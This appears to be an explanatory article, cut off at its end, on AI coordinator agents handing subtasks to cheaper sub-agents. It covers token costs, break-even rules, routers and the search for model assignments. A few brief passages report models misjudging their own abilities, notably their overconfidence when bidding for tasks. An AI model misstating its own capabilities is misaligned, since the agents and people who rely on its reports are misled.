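# Delegating tasks from capable to cheaper AI agents: estimating difficulty and capability

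## What delegating to a cheaper agent involves

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a file search or a test run, reads the result, and picks the next call, until it has finished its task. The best models cost many times more to run than small ones, and much of an agent's work is routine. When a capable agent delegates, it stays in charge of the task and hands parts of it to cheaper agents. This saves money if the capable agent can tell which parts the cheaper ones will get right, and if explaining and checking those parts costs less than doing them.

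### One bug and two agents

Suppose a calendar program shows some events on the wrong day. The program has several hundred source files, and the bug report doesn't mention any of them. The program's owner gives the report to a coding agent that runs on an expensive model. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) describes a system for such jobs, built on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The division of labour below comes from that paper.

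The expensive agent plans first. It needs to find where the program converts times between zones and a way to reproduce the bug reliably. This work takes more patience than judgement, so the agent writes a *brief*, meaning the instructions and context for another agent. Its instructions are to find the code that converts event times, explain how it works, write a short script that reproduces the bug, and answer in at most 150 words with file paths and line numbers. The agent that is responsible for the whole task and writes the briefs is called the *coordinator*, and an agent that receives a brief is called a *sub-agent*.

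The sub-agent runs on a small, cheap model and receives only the brief, not the rest of the coordinator's conversation. It searches the code, opens a dozen files (most of them irrelevant), writes the script and runs it. Then it reports that a function drops the time zone at line 212 of one file, and that the script prints the wrong date. The coordinator checks line 212 because Gu and Lin warn it, in a standing instruction, that reports can be wrong. It confirms the fault, writes the correction, and sends a second brief with instructions to run the script and the relevant tests and report only what fails. Nothing fails, so the job is complete.

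The coordinator received neither the irrelevant files nor the test logs. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, Gu and Lin counted about 24 code searches, 30 file readings and 12 test runs per task by one cheap model's sub-agents, which passed only their final reports to the coordinator. The *harness*, the software around the model, makes this separation possible. It runs the tool calls, manages the model's input and starts the sub-agents.

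Coordinators' briefs vary considerably in length and detail. In the same experiments, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote about 45 words per brief, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about 130, including specific questions such as how the program resolves a file path and where it keeps its cache.

### Why reading is the expensive part

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about four characters of English. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF about 125,000. Input tokens, which the model reads, cost less than output tokens, which it writes.

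Agents are more expensive than they would be if they read their material only once. A model keeps no memory between calls, so, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains, the harness resends the full *context* at every step: the instructions, the tool descriptions, and all earlier messages and tool results. If the context starts at *c* tokens and each step adds *a* tokens, *n* steps read *nc* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total, and the second term grows with the square of the number of steps. An agent that starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per step reads 6.95 million tokens over 100 steps, of which only 119,000 are new.

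*Prompt caching* reduces the cost of re-reading. The provider stores its processing of the start of a request and charges much less when the next request begins in exactly the same way. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists these prices per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra: $8 for ordinary input, $10 for input written to the cache for half an hour, $0.40 for input read back from it, and $40 for output. The hundred steps above would cost $55.60 in input without a cache. With one, the new material would cost $1.19 and the re-reading $2.73. Re-reading is still the larger cost despite the 95% discount, but it falls faster than the number of steps, so taking fifty steps instead of a hundred would reduce it to $0.86. Delegent includes this lesson in its instruction to the coordinator: "the cheapest plan is the one with the fewest steps of your own."

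Measurements match the arithmetic. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from public software projects. The average task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a coding puzzle answered in one go. In a breakdown of Claude Sonnet 4.5's spending, reading from the cache was the largest cost in every phase, from setup to the final summary. They also traced one bug in an astronomy library through 31 rounds. The cost of re-reading rose slowly and steadily, and the jumps came when the agent read something new, such as a file or test output.

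Using a sub-agent removes those jumps from the coordinator's bill, along with the cost of re-reading after each one. With GPT-6.2 Astra as the coordinator, a 10,000-token test log that enters the context at step 20 of 100 costs $0.10 at first and another $0.32 to re-read over the next eighty steps. A 150-word report on the same log costs less than a cent over the same steps. The sub-agent still has to read the log, but at a much lower price.

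*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) lists the prices of fourteen models on 21 August 2026. Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20 and $1.20. Fable 5 was therefore fifty times as expensive for input and about forty times as expensive for output. The gap has since widened. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which is eighty times the $0.10 and $0.50 listed for GPT-6 Luna in OpenAI's October enterprise price list.

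These ratios overstate the saving on a real job for two reasons. First, models differ in how many tokens they need for the same result. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks. Second, each model has its own cache, so a model that takes over a conversation has to read it for the first time. At Anthropic's prices, re-reading 100,000 cached tokens costs $0.02 on Claude Opus 5.5, while a first reading of the same tokens costs $0.10 on Claude Haiku 4.5, whose list price is a quarter as high. Switching a long conversation to a cheaper model for a few steps can therefore cost more than continuing with the original one. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) advises, "If you need a cheaper model, use a subagent." A subagent starts from a short brief instead of the full conversation.

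A sub-agent can run on the same model as its coordinator. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code, a user-defined sub-agent does so unless someone chooses another model. This keeps the coordinator's context short but does not change the price per token. Delegent adds a cheaper model. With it, the *frontier cost* (the cost of the expensive model's tokens alone) fell to about a third on DeepSWE.

### Routers, cascades and coordinators

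Other ways to combine a cheap model with an expensive one require different judgements. A *router* reads the calendar bug report and picks one model to do the entire job, so it has to estimate each model's chance of success from the report alone. A *cascade* gives the whole job to the cheap model and checks the result, for example by running the project's tests. If the check fails, a stronger model takes over. A cascade needs a check that catches bad work instead of a forecast, and the cheap attempt costs money even when it fails.

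Both arrangements require the cheap model to solve the whole task at least some of the time, whereas a coordinator delegates only parts of it. The coordinator can fix a bug itself and delegate the search for it, so a model too weak to fix any bugs may still be worth using. But the coordinator has more to judge: where to divide the task, how likely the sub-agent is to complete each part, how much to include in the brief, and how closely to check the results.

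Checking a sub-agent's work can cancel out the saving from delegating it. If the coordinator reads everything the sub-agent read, it pays for those tokens a second time. For code, Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, an engineer's account of his own systems, recommends that the reviewer read the change and the specification but not the session, because a list of changed lines is much shorter than the material someone had to read to produce it. A report like "the fault is at line 212" takes even less reading to check, but there is no such shortcut for "no other part of the program has this fault". A coordinator should consider this difference before it delegates.

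### Difficulty depends on who does the task, and with what

It is natural to speak of easy and hard tasks as if the difficulty sat in the task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, define complexity in this way, as the difficulty "inherent in the task". For a coordinator that is the wrong quantity. It needs the chance that this particular agent, with these tools and this brief, will fail:

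difficulty = 1 − P(success | task, agent, tools, brief)

If a company wants to know which of its 40,000 contracts allows termination at 90 days' notice, an agent that can search the contracts can find out with a query or two. Without the search tool, neither that agent nor the most expensive model on the market can answer, because the contracts were never in their training data.

Weaker tools usually have milder effects. Gu and Lin had the same model answer questions from one search benchmark using two document collections. The first was a set of files, from which a command could extract only the matching lines. The second was a large web collection behind a search engine that returned whole documents, and answering from it took more than twice as much reading. The collections also differed, so the tools may not account for all of the gap, but a coordinator that relied on the first setting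 to estimate the reading needed in the second would have been too low by more than half.

The choice of agent also matters on some tasks. Of the 500 bug reports that Bai and colleagues used, all eight models solved 230 and all eight failed on 100. On the other 170, about a third, the outcome depended on the model. Human ratings of difficulty are a poor substitute for trying the task. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.32 between experts' estimates of how long each fix would take a professional and the number of tokens the models used. About one in nine of the tasks rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average quarter-hour task. Token use is only a rough stand-in for the chance of failure, but a coordinator that relies on human ratings will at least misjudge its costs.

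Dividing a task into parts changes its difficulty more than anything else. Gu and Lin tried the 2-billion-parameter model MiniCPM5-2B alone on 30 DeepSWE tasks, and it solved none. When it instead worked as a sub-agent, searching code and running tests while GPT-6.1 Sol fixed the bugs, the pair solved as many tasks as GPT-6.1 Sol did alone.

How well the brief is written also matters. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured the same coding tasks under different specifications and found that careful wording substantially cut token use on some of them. A capable coordinator is prone to leave things out of the brief. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where a wide gap in experience between two people leads to errors because the senior one assumes knowledge that the junior one lacks, gives an under-specified order, and hears no objection. They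 expect the same between AI agents, since models tend to comply with requests they ought to question.

A coordinator's knowledge of a sub-agent, called the sub-agent's *capability profile*, has to include its success rates on different kinds of subtask, its costs, and the tools it had when those rates were measured, so the profile cannot be one number per model.

### Calibration and discrimination

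A coordinator's estimates of each subtask's chance of success can be accurate in two separate ways. *Calibration* means that the estimates match the actual success rates, so about 80% of the subtasks given an 80% chance succeed. *Discrimination* means that the subtasks that succeed get higher estimates than the ones that fail. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

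Say a sub-agent would solve six of ten subtasks, and delegating pays whenever its chance of success is above 70%. (How to work out that threshold, the break-even success rate, is a matter for the next section.) Three coordinators make their forecasts:

| Coordinator | Stated chances | Calibrated? | AUROC | What it delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for all ten | Yes | 0.5 | Nothing |
| B | 95% for the six successes, 90% for the four failures | No: the average is 93%, the true rate 60% | 1.0 | All ten, including four failures |
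| C | 80% for five, of which four succeed; 40% for five, of which two succeed | Yes | 0.71 | Five, of which four succeed |

A is well calibrated, but its forecasts can't help it choose between subtasks because it gives every subtask the same number, and changing its threshold wouldn't fix that. B is very overconfident, but its forecasts still separate the subtasks it should delegate from the rest. Someone who saw B's record could raise its threshold from 70% to 92%, and B would then delegate exactly the right six. Poor calibration is therefore easier to fix than an inability to tell subtasks apart, provided that somebody keeps a record of outcomes.

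Real forecasts tend to have both faults. Bai and colleagues had their eight models look at the code for each task and predict, before starting work, how many tokens they would need. The correlation between predicted and actual usage was never above 0.39, and every model guessed too low. Multiplying the predictions by a constant would reduce the underestimation but would not change the correlation.

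### Two older versions of the problem

Computer scientists studied how to match tasks to methods long before language models. In *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1976), John Rice asked how to pick the best algorithm for a given problem when no algorithm is best on all of them. He proposed measuring features of the problem that are easy to measure, then finding a rule that maps those features to the algorithm with the best expected performance. A router is this kind of rule applied to models instead of algorithms.

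In Reid Smith's *contract net protocol* (1980), as Tomašev and colleagues describe it, an agent announces a task, other agents submit bids based on their capabilities, and the announcer picks the most suitable bidder. Tomašev and colleagues propose similar markets for today's agents, with digital certificates to back up the claims in the bids. The certificates are needed because bidders may misjudge their own abilities, and Tomašev and colleagues note that current models are prone to overconfidence even when they are wrong.

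In both schemes, the task is fixed before selection begins. A coordinator divides the task and writes the brief, so it partly determines how hard each piece will be for the agent that gets it. This gives it options that Rice's selector lacked, but it also means that past success rates on whole tasks, the easiest records to get, can be a poor guide to performance on the pieces.

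## The delegation decision as a planning problem

For a single subtask, a coordinator compares the cost of doing the work itself with the cost of a brief, a sub-agent's attempt and a review, plus the risk that the attempt fails. With a few simplifying assumptions, this comparison can be written in one line. The hard parts are estimating its inputs and planning a whole task, where the subtasks' costs and risks depend on one another.

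### A break-even rule for one subtask

Let *D* be what the coordinator would spend on doing the subtask itself, and assume for now that it would succeed. Delegating costs *b* for the brief, *w* for the sub-agent's work and *r* for the review. The sub-agent succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the review catches the failure with probability *d*, and the coordinator then does the subtask itself for *D*. If the review misses the failure, it causes a loss *L* later, perhaps because other work builds on a wrong result. Delegating is cheaper on average when

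b + w + r + (1 − p)[dD + (1 − d)L] < D

Solving for *p* gives the success rate above which delegation pays:

break-even success rate = 1 − (D − b − w − r) / [dD + (1 − d)L]

Suppose the subtask would cost the coordinator $1, the brief and the review cost $0.10 each, and the sub-agent's work costs $0.05. If the review catches every failure, the break-even success rate is 1 − 0.75/1 = 0.25, so a sub-agent that fails seven times out of ten is still worth using. If the review catches only 80% of failures and each one it misses costs $5, the average failure costs $1.80 instead of $1, which raises the break-even rate to about 0.58.

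Once the sub-agent is this cheap, making it cheaper hardly helps. With a perfect review, a free sub-agent would lower the break-even rate from 0.25 to 0.20, while halving the cost of the brief and the review would lower it to 0.15. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of small models on coding work, also counts what the coordinator spends on reading before it writes the brief. If the coordinator has to read the same files to explain a fix as to make it, *b* comes close to *D* and delegating saves little.

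The rule assumes that the coordinator always succeeds, which biases it against delegation. If the coordinator fails undetected 5% of the time and each failure costs $5, its own work costs $1.25 on average. The break-even rate with the imperfect review then falls from 0.58 to 0.50. The rule also ignores good work that a review wrongly rejects, and accounting for it would raise the break-even rate.

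### Checkable, reversible and large enough

In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a general framework for delegation between agents. The paper reports no experiments, so its advice is supported only by reasoning, but the framework is useful for thinking about where the terms of the rule come from.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a task by eleven attributes, several of which correspond to terms in the rule. *Verifiability* is how easy and cheap it is to check the result, so it largely determines *r* and *d*. It is high for a mathematical proof that a program can check and low for open-ended research. *Criticality* is how bad a failure would be, and *reversibility* is how far someone can undo the effects, so together they set *L*. Drafting an email is reversible but sending it isn't, so a coordinator has reason to delegate the draft and send the message itself.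 *Contextuality* is how much background the task requires, and more background means a longer brief. If a reversible subtask fails, they would let the system delegate it again automatically, but if an irreversible and critical one fails, they would have the system stop or call a human.

Their main rule for dividing a task is "contract-first decomposition", which says a coordinator should delegate a subtask only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, expensive or complicated to check, the coordinator should keep splitting the subtask until the pieces match the checks it has, such as unit tests. Better checks raise *d* towards 1, which lowers the required success rate in the example above from 58% to 25%.

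They also expect a *complexity floor*, a size below which delegation isn't worth the overhead of specifying the work, checking it and deciding who should do it. The floor follows from the break-even rule. If a subtask would cost the coordinator $0.20 and the brief and review still cost $0.10 each, even a free and flawless sub-agent saves nothing. Gu and Lin measured something close to this in their coding trials. On tasks that took fewer than 25 model calls, delegation cut the frontier cost only to about 60% of the cost of using the expensive model alone, and on 11% of those tasks it raised the cost. On tasks of more than 200 calls, the frontier cost fell to about a quarter.

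Contract-first decomposition and the complexity floor can conflict. Splitting a $1 subtask into ten pieces may make each piece easy to check, but if each needs a $0.10 brief and a $0.10 review, briefing and review alone cost $2. The coordinator can put several pieces into one brief, or rely on a check that costs almost nothing, such as an existing test suite. If neither is possible, the coordinator should probably do the work itself.

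### What an estimate of difficulty is worth

A coordinator needs to know how hard a subtask is only if the answer would change what it does. Suppose half of its subtasks have a success rate of 0.9 and half have a rate of 0.1, with the same costs as before. The coordinator can delegate everything, delegate nothing, or sort the subtasks perfectly and delegate only the easy half.

| Average cost per subtask | Review catches every failure | Review misses 20% of failures, at $5 each |
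|---|---|---|
| Delegate everything | $0.75 | $1.15 |
| Delegate nothing | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Delegate only the easy half | $0.675 | $0.715 |
| Most that an estimate can save | $0.075 | $0.285 |

With a perfect review, the best policy without any estimate is to delegate everything. Perfect knowledge of difficulty saves only $0.075 more, because the review limits the average loss from delegating a hard subtask to $0.15. With the imperfect review, the best policy without an estimate is to delegate nothing, and perfect knowledge of difficulty saves almost four times as much as it does with the perfect review. Good reviews and good estimates are therefore partial substitutes. If the hard half of the subtasks had a success rate of 0.3 instead of 0.1, an estimate would be worth nothing with a perfect review, because both halves would be above the break-even rate of 0.25.

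The two kinds of mistake also cost different amounts. With a perfect review, keeping an easy subtask wastes $0.65 and delegating a hard one wastes $0.15, so a coordinator in doubt should delegate. With the imperfect review, keeping an easy subtask wastes $0.57 and delegating a hard one wastes $0.87, so a coordinator in doubt should keep the subtask. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a formal model of workers who can hand tasks to an AI and check its output, describes the same two errors. Workers who overestimate the AI's success rate delegate too much and the quality of their work falls, while workers who underestimate it do more by hand and lose some of the gains.

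The authority gradient that Tomašev and colleagues describe can lead a much more capable coordinator to overestimate a sub-agent and give it a task that is too hard, as well as to brief it poorly. They also point out that the coordinator has to judge its own abilities, because it can always do the work itself. Based on the numbers above, overestimating a sub-agent is a minor mistake if the coordinator has good tests and a serious one if it doesn't.

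Estimates cost money too. In *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026), Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat the choice of whether to buy a better one as a version of Pandora's box, a search problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. Each box holds a prize of unknown value *V*, and opening it costs *c*. A box's *reservation price* *u* is the value of an alternative at which opening the box stops being worthwhile:

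E[max(V − u, 0)] = c

If Pandora can take a prize only from a box she has opened, her best policy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop when the best prize so far exceeds the reservation price of every unopened box.

For the coordinator, the prize is the saving from delegating a subtask. With a perfect review, delegating saves $0.65 on an easy subtask and loses $0.15 on a hard one, and the two are equally likely. If a closer look costs $0.05 and reveals whether the subtask is easy or hard, the reservation price *u* solves 0.5 × (0.65 − *u*) = 0.05, which gives $0.55. A coordinator with another option worth more than $0.55 should take it without looking. Otherwise it also has to consider delegating without looking, which saves $0.25 on average. Looking first and delegating only the easy subtasks saves an average of $0.325 minus the $0.05 for the look, or $0.275,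 so looking first is slightly better here.

The option to choose blind makes finding the best policy NP-hard when there are many boxes, meaning that no known efficient method works in every case. Fisch and colleagues therefore use a simpler policy that holds one model back as the blind choice and applies Weitzman's rule to the rest. They tested it with a cheap estimator, which averages a model's past results on similar prompts, and a costly one, which is a small trained model. On mathematics problems, the costly estimator read the first 20 tokens of the candidate model's reasoning. It reduced the mean squared error of the estimates from 0.154 to 0.096 and cost 5.8 times as much. For models that look up documents, it read the search results, reduced the error from 0.175 to 0.109, and cost over 7,000 times as much. Their router chose about as well as one that always bought the costly estimate,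 but bought it far less often. Even the factor of 7,000 may not matter much to a coordinator, because both estimators may be cheap next to an hour of agent work.

### Errors compound along a plan

If a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability 0.95, the plan succeeds 60% of the time. At 0.90 per step, it succeeds only 35% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that even at 0.99 per step, the chance of getting every step right falls below half at 69 steps.

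Multiplying success rates in this way gives only a baseline. The real figure can be higher, because agents sometimes recover from errors, or lower, because an early error sometimes makes later steps harder. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should calculate the baseline from short, separate stages and compare it with the agent's success rate on the whole task. For example, an agent that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something besides ordinary compounding must be causing failures.

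They cite ChainSWE, a benchmark of 304 software issues arranged in 100 chains, as evidence that this happens. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each started from a correct copy of the program, but 36.5% when each started from code containing the agent's own earlier changes. These are rates per bug, so the drop isn't just due to more chances to fail. Of 663 failures later in the chains, 318 were on bugs that the same systems had solved from the correct copy. On SWE-Milestone, another benchmark, agents scored about 80% or higher on milestones they attempted separately, but the best score for working through them continuously was 38%. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that part of this second gap may be ordinary compounding.

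A coordinator that knows a sub-agent's success rate on isolated subtasks will therefore be too optimistic about a chain of them, unless it corrects errors between steps. Reviewing each step thus also makes the whole plan more likely to succeed. If each of ten steps has a success rate of 90%, the review catches 80% of failures, and the coordinator successfully redoes those steps, each step ends up right 98% of the time and the plan succeeds 82% of the time instead of 35%. Self-checking by the sub-agent is a poor substitute. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that across 2,518 recorded runs, agents rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover from their first mistake, though harder tasks may account for some of that.

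Compounding also makes *L* vary between steps. A missed error in the first step can do more damage than one in the last because it can also ruin the nine steps that follow. A coordinator with limited capacity for review should use more of it on early steps, or on the steps that most of the others depend on.

### Where to cut the task

The calculations so far take the steps as given, but the coordinator chooses the steps, and its choice changes their success rates. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. A model with a 1% error rate per move would be expected to make its first error after about a hundred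 moves.

Their system made a separate model call for each move and gave the call only what it needed for that move. It asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ]

With *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 3, that is 99.9%. The system completed the whole puzzle without an error, and relatively small models without extended reasoning were good enough.

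This worked because Meyerson and colleagues assumed that someone had already defined the steps. A fixed template filled in each prompt, so the equivalent of the brief took almost no effort, and voting replaced the review. Voting also requires the right answer to be more likely than any particular wrong one. If a model usually makes the same mistake, adding votes makes that mistake more likely to win. The calendar bug from the previous section has no ready-made list of steps, and finding one is much of the expensive agent's job.

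Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, give a more general account of where to divide a task. They treat a finished run as a graph in which each step is a point. A line joins an earlier step to a later one if the agent would have done noticeably worse at the later step without what it learned at the earlier one. A line is a *bridge* if removing it splits the graph in two. They prove that dividing the work at a bridge never increases the total context that the agents read. But the full graph isn't available until the work is finished, so a coordinator has to guess where the bridges will be.

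Dividing a task badly can produce worse results than not dividing it. Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with several ways of dividing the work, using the same model in every role so that neither a price advantage nor a weaker sub-agent could affect the result. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks whose steps depend closely on one another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 76.7% alone, while three general-purpose methods for dividing the work solved between 67.5% and 71.5%. On AgentIF-OneDay, a set of everyday assistant tasks, the single agent scored 53.6, and two of the same three methods did better, with a top score of 65.9. Yuan and colleagues' own method, which starts a sub-agent only where it predicts a bridge, scored 71.8 on the everyday tasks and 75.5% on Terminal-Bench. It still didn't beat the single agent on the closely linked tasks, so it is sometimes best not to divide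 a task at all.

### Difficulty that only shows up during the work

The difficulty of a bug may only become clear once the agent opens the code. *SWE-Router* (2026), which studies when to switch models partway through a programming task, proves that seeing the start of an attempt can't lower the expected value of the best possible choice of model. Let *Q* be the task description, *S* the description plus the first few turns of a cheap model's attempt, and *V* the expected value of the best choice given some information. Then *V*(*S*) ≥ *V*(*Q*), because a perfect decision-maker can ignore information it doesn't need. Real routers can misread the extra information, and the inequality leaves out the cost of the first few turns. Designing a cascade therefore involves deciding whether a trial run is worth its cost.

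The theorem gives a coordinator a reason to revise its plan as results come in. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the coordinator draft several ways of dividing the task, get estimates of success, cost and duration for each, and keep the rejected drafts in its context in case it needs them. They say it should reconsider the plan when, for example, an intermediate result fails a check, a sub-agent exceeds its budget or stops responding, or the task itself changes. One drawback of switching sub-agents is that the new one starts without the old one's context. They also warn that a task could bounce between two agents that are both barely able to do it, and propose waiting periods or rising fees to prevent this.

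### Searching for the best assignment

After dividing the task into subtasks, the coordinator still has to decide which model does each one. With five models and ten subtasks, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible assignments. If the best model for each subtask didn't depend on which models did the other subtasks, the coordinator could make ten separate choices and compare only 50 options in all.

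They do depend on one another, and the *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (Hua, Karne and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. It tested every pairing of nine models as planner and solver on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest model on its own but the worst planner. It tended to answer from memory and bypass the solver, which had the search tools. The system got 31.7% of questions right with Opus in both roles, and 74.3% with Ministral 3 8B, the cheapest planner, passing the questions to Opus as solver. A planner that relies too heavily on its own knowledge can evidently do more harm than a weaker one that delegates.

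Researchers have looked for ways to search these assignments without trying them all. LLMSelector, which Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) describe in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, works on fixed pipelines, in which the number of model calls, or *modules*, and the flow of information between them never change. It looks for the most accurate assignment and ignores price. Its guarantee depends on a few assumptions:

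- Better work by any module never makes the final result worse.
- The ranking of models for one module is the same whichever models do the other jobs.
- Switching to a better model in one module never hurts the work of another.
- Each query has only one best assignment.

Under these assumptions, LLMSelector can choose a model for one module at a time, trying every model and keeping the best before moving on to the next module. With ten modules and five models, this takes 50 trials per query instead of 9.8 million. Hua and colleagues' result doesn't necessarily contradict the assumptions, since a small model could rank first as a planner. The assumptions fail if the ranking of models in one module depends on which models are used in the others. For example, a planner that answers from memory could beat one that delegates when the solver is poor, but lose to it when the solver is good. Chen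 and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions don't always hold, but say the method can still work when they fail.

LLMSelector also needs to measure how well each module did its part, which may not be clear from the final answer. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a synthetic test in which one module finds an arithmetic question in a long table and a second answers it. With GPT-4o mini in both modules, changing the model in either one alone didn't improve the final answers, so a search based only on those answers got stuck. LLMSelector has another language model read each module's inputs and outputs and judge its work separately. That judge identified Claude 3.5 Sonnet as good at finding the question, even while the second module was still getting the answer wrong. Within 10 of a possible 25 trials, the search paired it with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the pair answered every question correctly.

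In tests with ten models from 2024, LLMSelector's assignments beat the best single model on all six tasks. The gains were 70 and 56 percentage points on the two tasks that used this find-and-answer pipeline, and 5 to 11 points on the other four, which included predicting the output of programs and checking facts.

SCOPE, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), brings in price. It looks for the cheapest assignment whose average quality is at least 99% of what the pipeline achieves with an expensive model in every module. In their experiments that model was GPT-5.2, and the candidates were 23 models in pipelines of three to five modules, which allows up to 6.4 million assignments. A full test of one assignment on 500 queries could cost about $12, so SCOPE avoids full tests where it can. It proceeds as follows:

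1. It runs a varied set of assignments on a few queries to get a rough idea of their costs and quality.
2. For every assignment, including ones it hasn't tried, it calculates a range of plausible values for average cost and quality.
3. Among the assignments that could plausibly meet the quality requirement, it picks the one with the lowest plausible cost.
4. It runs this assignment one query at a time, starting with the queries that will narrow the ranges most, and drops it as soon as the ranges show that it is too poor or too expensive.

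On a task of filling in missing table entries, SCOPE dropped 79% of the assignments it considered within the first 40 queries.

SCOPE can make predictions about untried assignments because it assumes that similar assignments behave similarly. Two assignments are more similar when more of their modules use the same model. Huang and colleagues prove that under this assumption, and a mild one about random noise, the assignment SCOPE returns meets the quality requirement with high probability, and its cost approaches the lowest possible as the search budget grows. The proof relies on a limit on how sharply results can change between similar assignments. In practice nobody knows that limit, and Huang and colleagues tuned it as a setting. The changes can be large: on HotpotQA, changing only the planner moved accuracy by more than 40 points.

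On queries that it hadn't used in the search, SCOPE's assignments cost between 2% and 5% as much as using GPT-5.2 throughout, with higher average quality on all three tasks. The savings are large, but the comparison makes them look somewhat better than they are, because GPT-5.2, the most expensive model, was evidently a poor choice for these tasks. When filling in missing entries, GPT-5.2 throughout scored 0.74, while SCOPE and even a random search found assignments that scored 0.88. On reformatting data, random search's assignment scored 0.51 and SCOPE's scored 0.39, although random search's cost about twice as much.

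Some users would rather see the available trade-offs than set a quality requirement in advance. *Which Model for Which Role?* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for them that searches for all the assignments that no other assignment beats on both quality and cost. In tests on workflows with up to 1,681 possible assignments, the method found a substantial share of the unbeaten ones for about 10% of the cost of testing every assignment, and most of them for 30%.

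All of these searches need a fixed pipeline and a stock of queries with known answers, and the search must save more than it costs. SCOPE's budget for turning questions into database queries was $30, and the assignment it found saved about 2.3 cents per question compared with using GPT-5.2 throughout, so it would take about 1,300 questions to recover the $30. A company that runs the same pipeline every day will recover it quickly. A coordinator that divides each new job differently may never run the same plan twice, so it can't search for the best assignment this way. It can still reuse what it learns about recurring kinds of subtask, such as searching code or running tests.

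## Offline tables of model results: how well routers pick a model

The cheapest way to judge what a model can do is to look at how it did before. To test routers, researchers have built large tables of past results. They give many models the same questions, grade every answer, and store the grades with a row for each question and a column for each model. To score a new router, they look up whether the model it picked for each question answered correctly. No model has to run again, so comparing dozens of routers costs little more than comparing two.

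### Scoring a router

Suppose three models answer four questions, and their costs are fractions of what the large model costs.

| | Small (cost 0.1) | Medium (cost 0.3) | Large (cost 1.0) | A router's pick | The oracle's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | right | right | Small | Small |
| Question 2 | wrong | wrong | right | Large | Large |
| Question 3 | wrong | right | wrong | Large | Medium |
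| Question 4 | right | wrong | right | Large | Small |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Average cost | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Cost-weighted score, λ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Cost-weighted score, λ = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.13 | −0.01 | 0.31 |

*Router accuracy* is the share of questions that the chosen model answered correctly. This router's accuracy is 75%, no better than using the large model for every question, but it costs less. The *oracle* is a hypothetical router that chooses using all the grades. It picks the cheapest model that answered correctly, so it fails only on questions that every model got wrong. Its accuracy here is 100%, so the *oracle gap*, the difference between the two accuracies, is 25 percentage points.

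The *cost-weighted score* puts accuracy and cost into one number. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, define it as

(1 − λ) × accuracy − λ × cost

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on saving money. At λ = 0.2 the router in the table beats all three models. At λ = 0.5 it loses to the small model, which is wrong half the time. A claim that one router is better than another therefore means little without the λ behind it.

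### Routing by nearest neighbours

Most routers estimate each model's chance of getting a question right and pick the model with the best score. One of the simplest ways to get these estimates is to look up similar questions. A small language model called an *encoder* turns each question into a list of several hundred numbers, and questions with similar wording and subject matter get similar lists. A *nearest-neighbour router* stores each training question's list and the models' grades on that question. When a new question arrives, the router finds the *k* stored questions with the closest lists and counts how many each model got right.

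Suppose *k* is 20, and the small model got 12 of the 20 neighbours right while the large one got 17. The router estimates their chances of answering correctly at 60% and 85%. With the costs from the table and λ = 0.2, the small model scores 0.46 and the large one 0.48, so the router picks the large one. At λ = 0.3, the scores are 0.39 and 0.30, so it picks the small one.

Only the encoder needs training, and it can be an off-the-shelf one. Adding a model only requires its grades on the stored questions. A coordinator could keep the same kind of record for its sub-agents' past subtasks.

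### Most routers end up level

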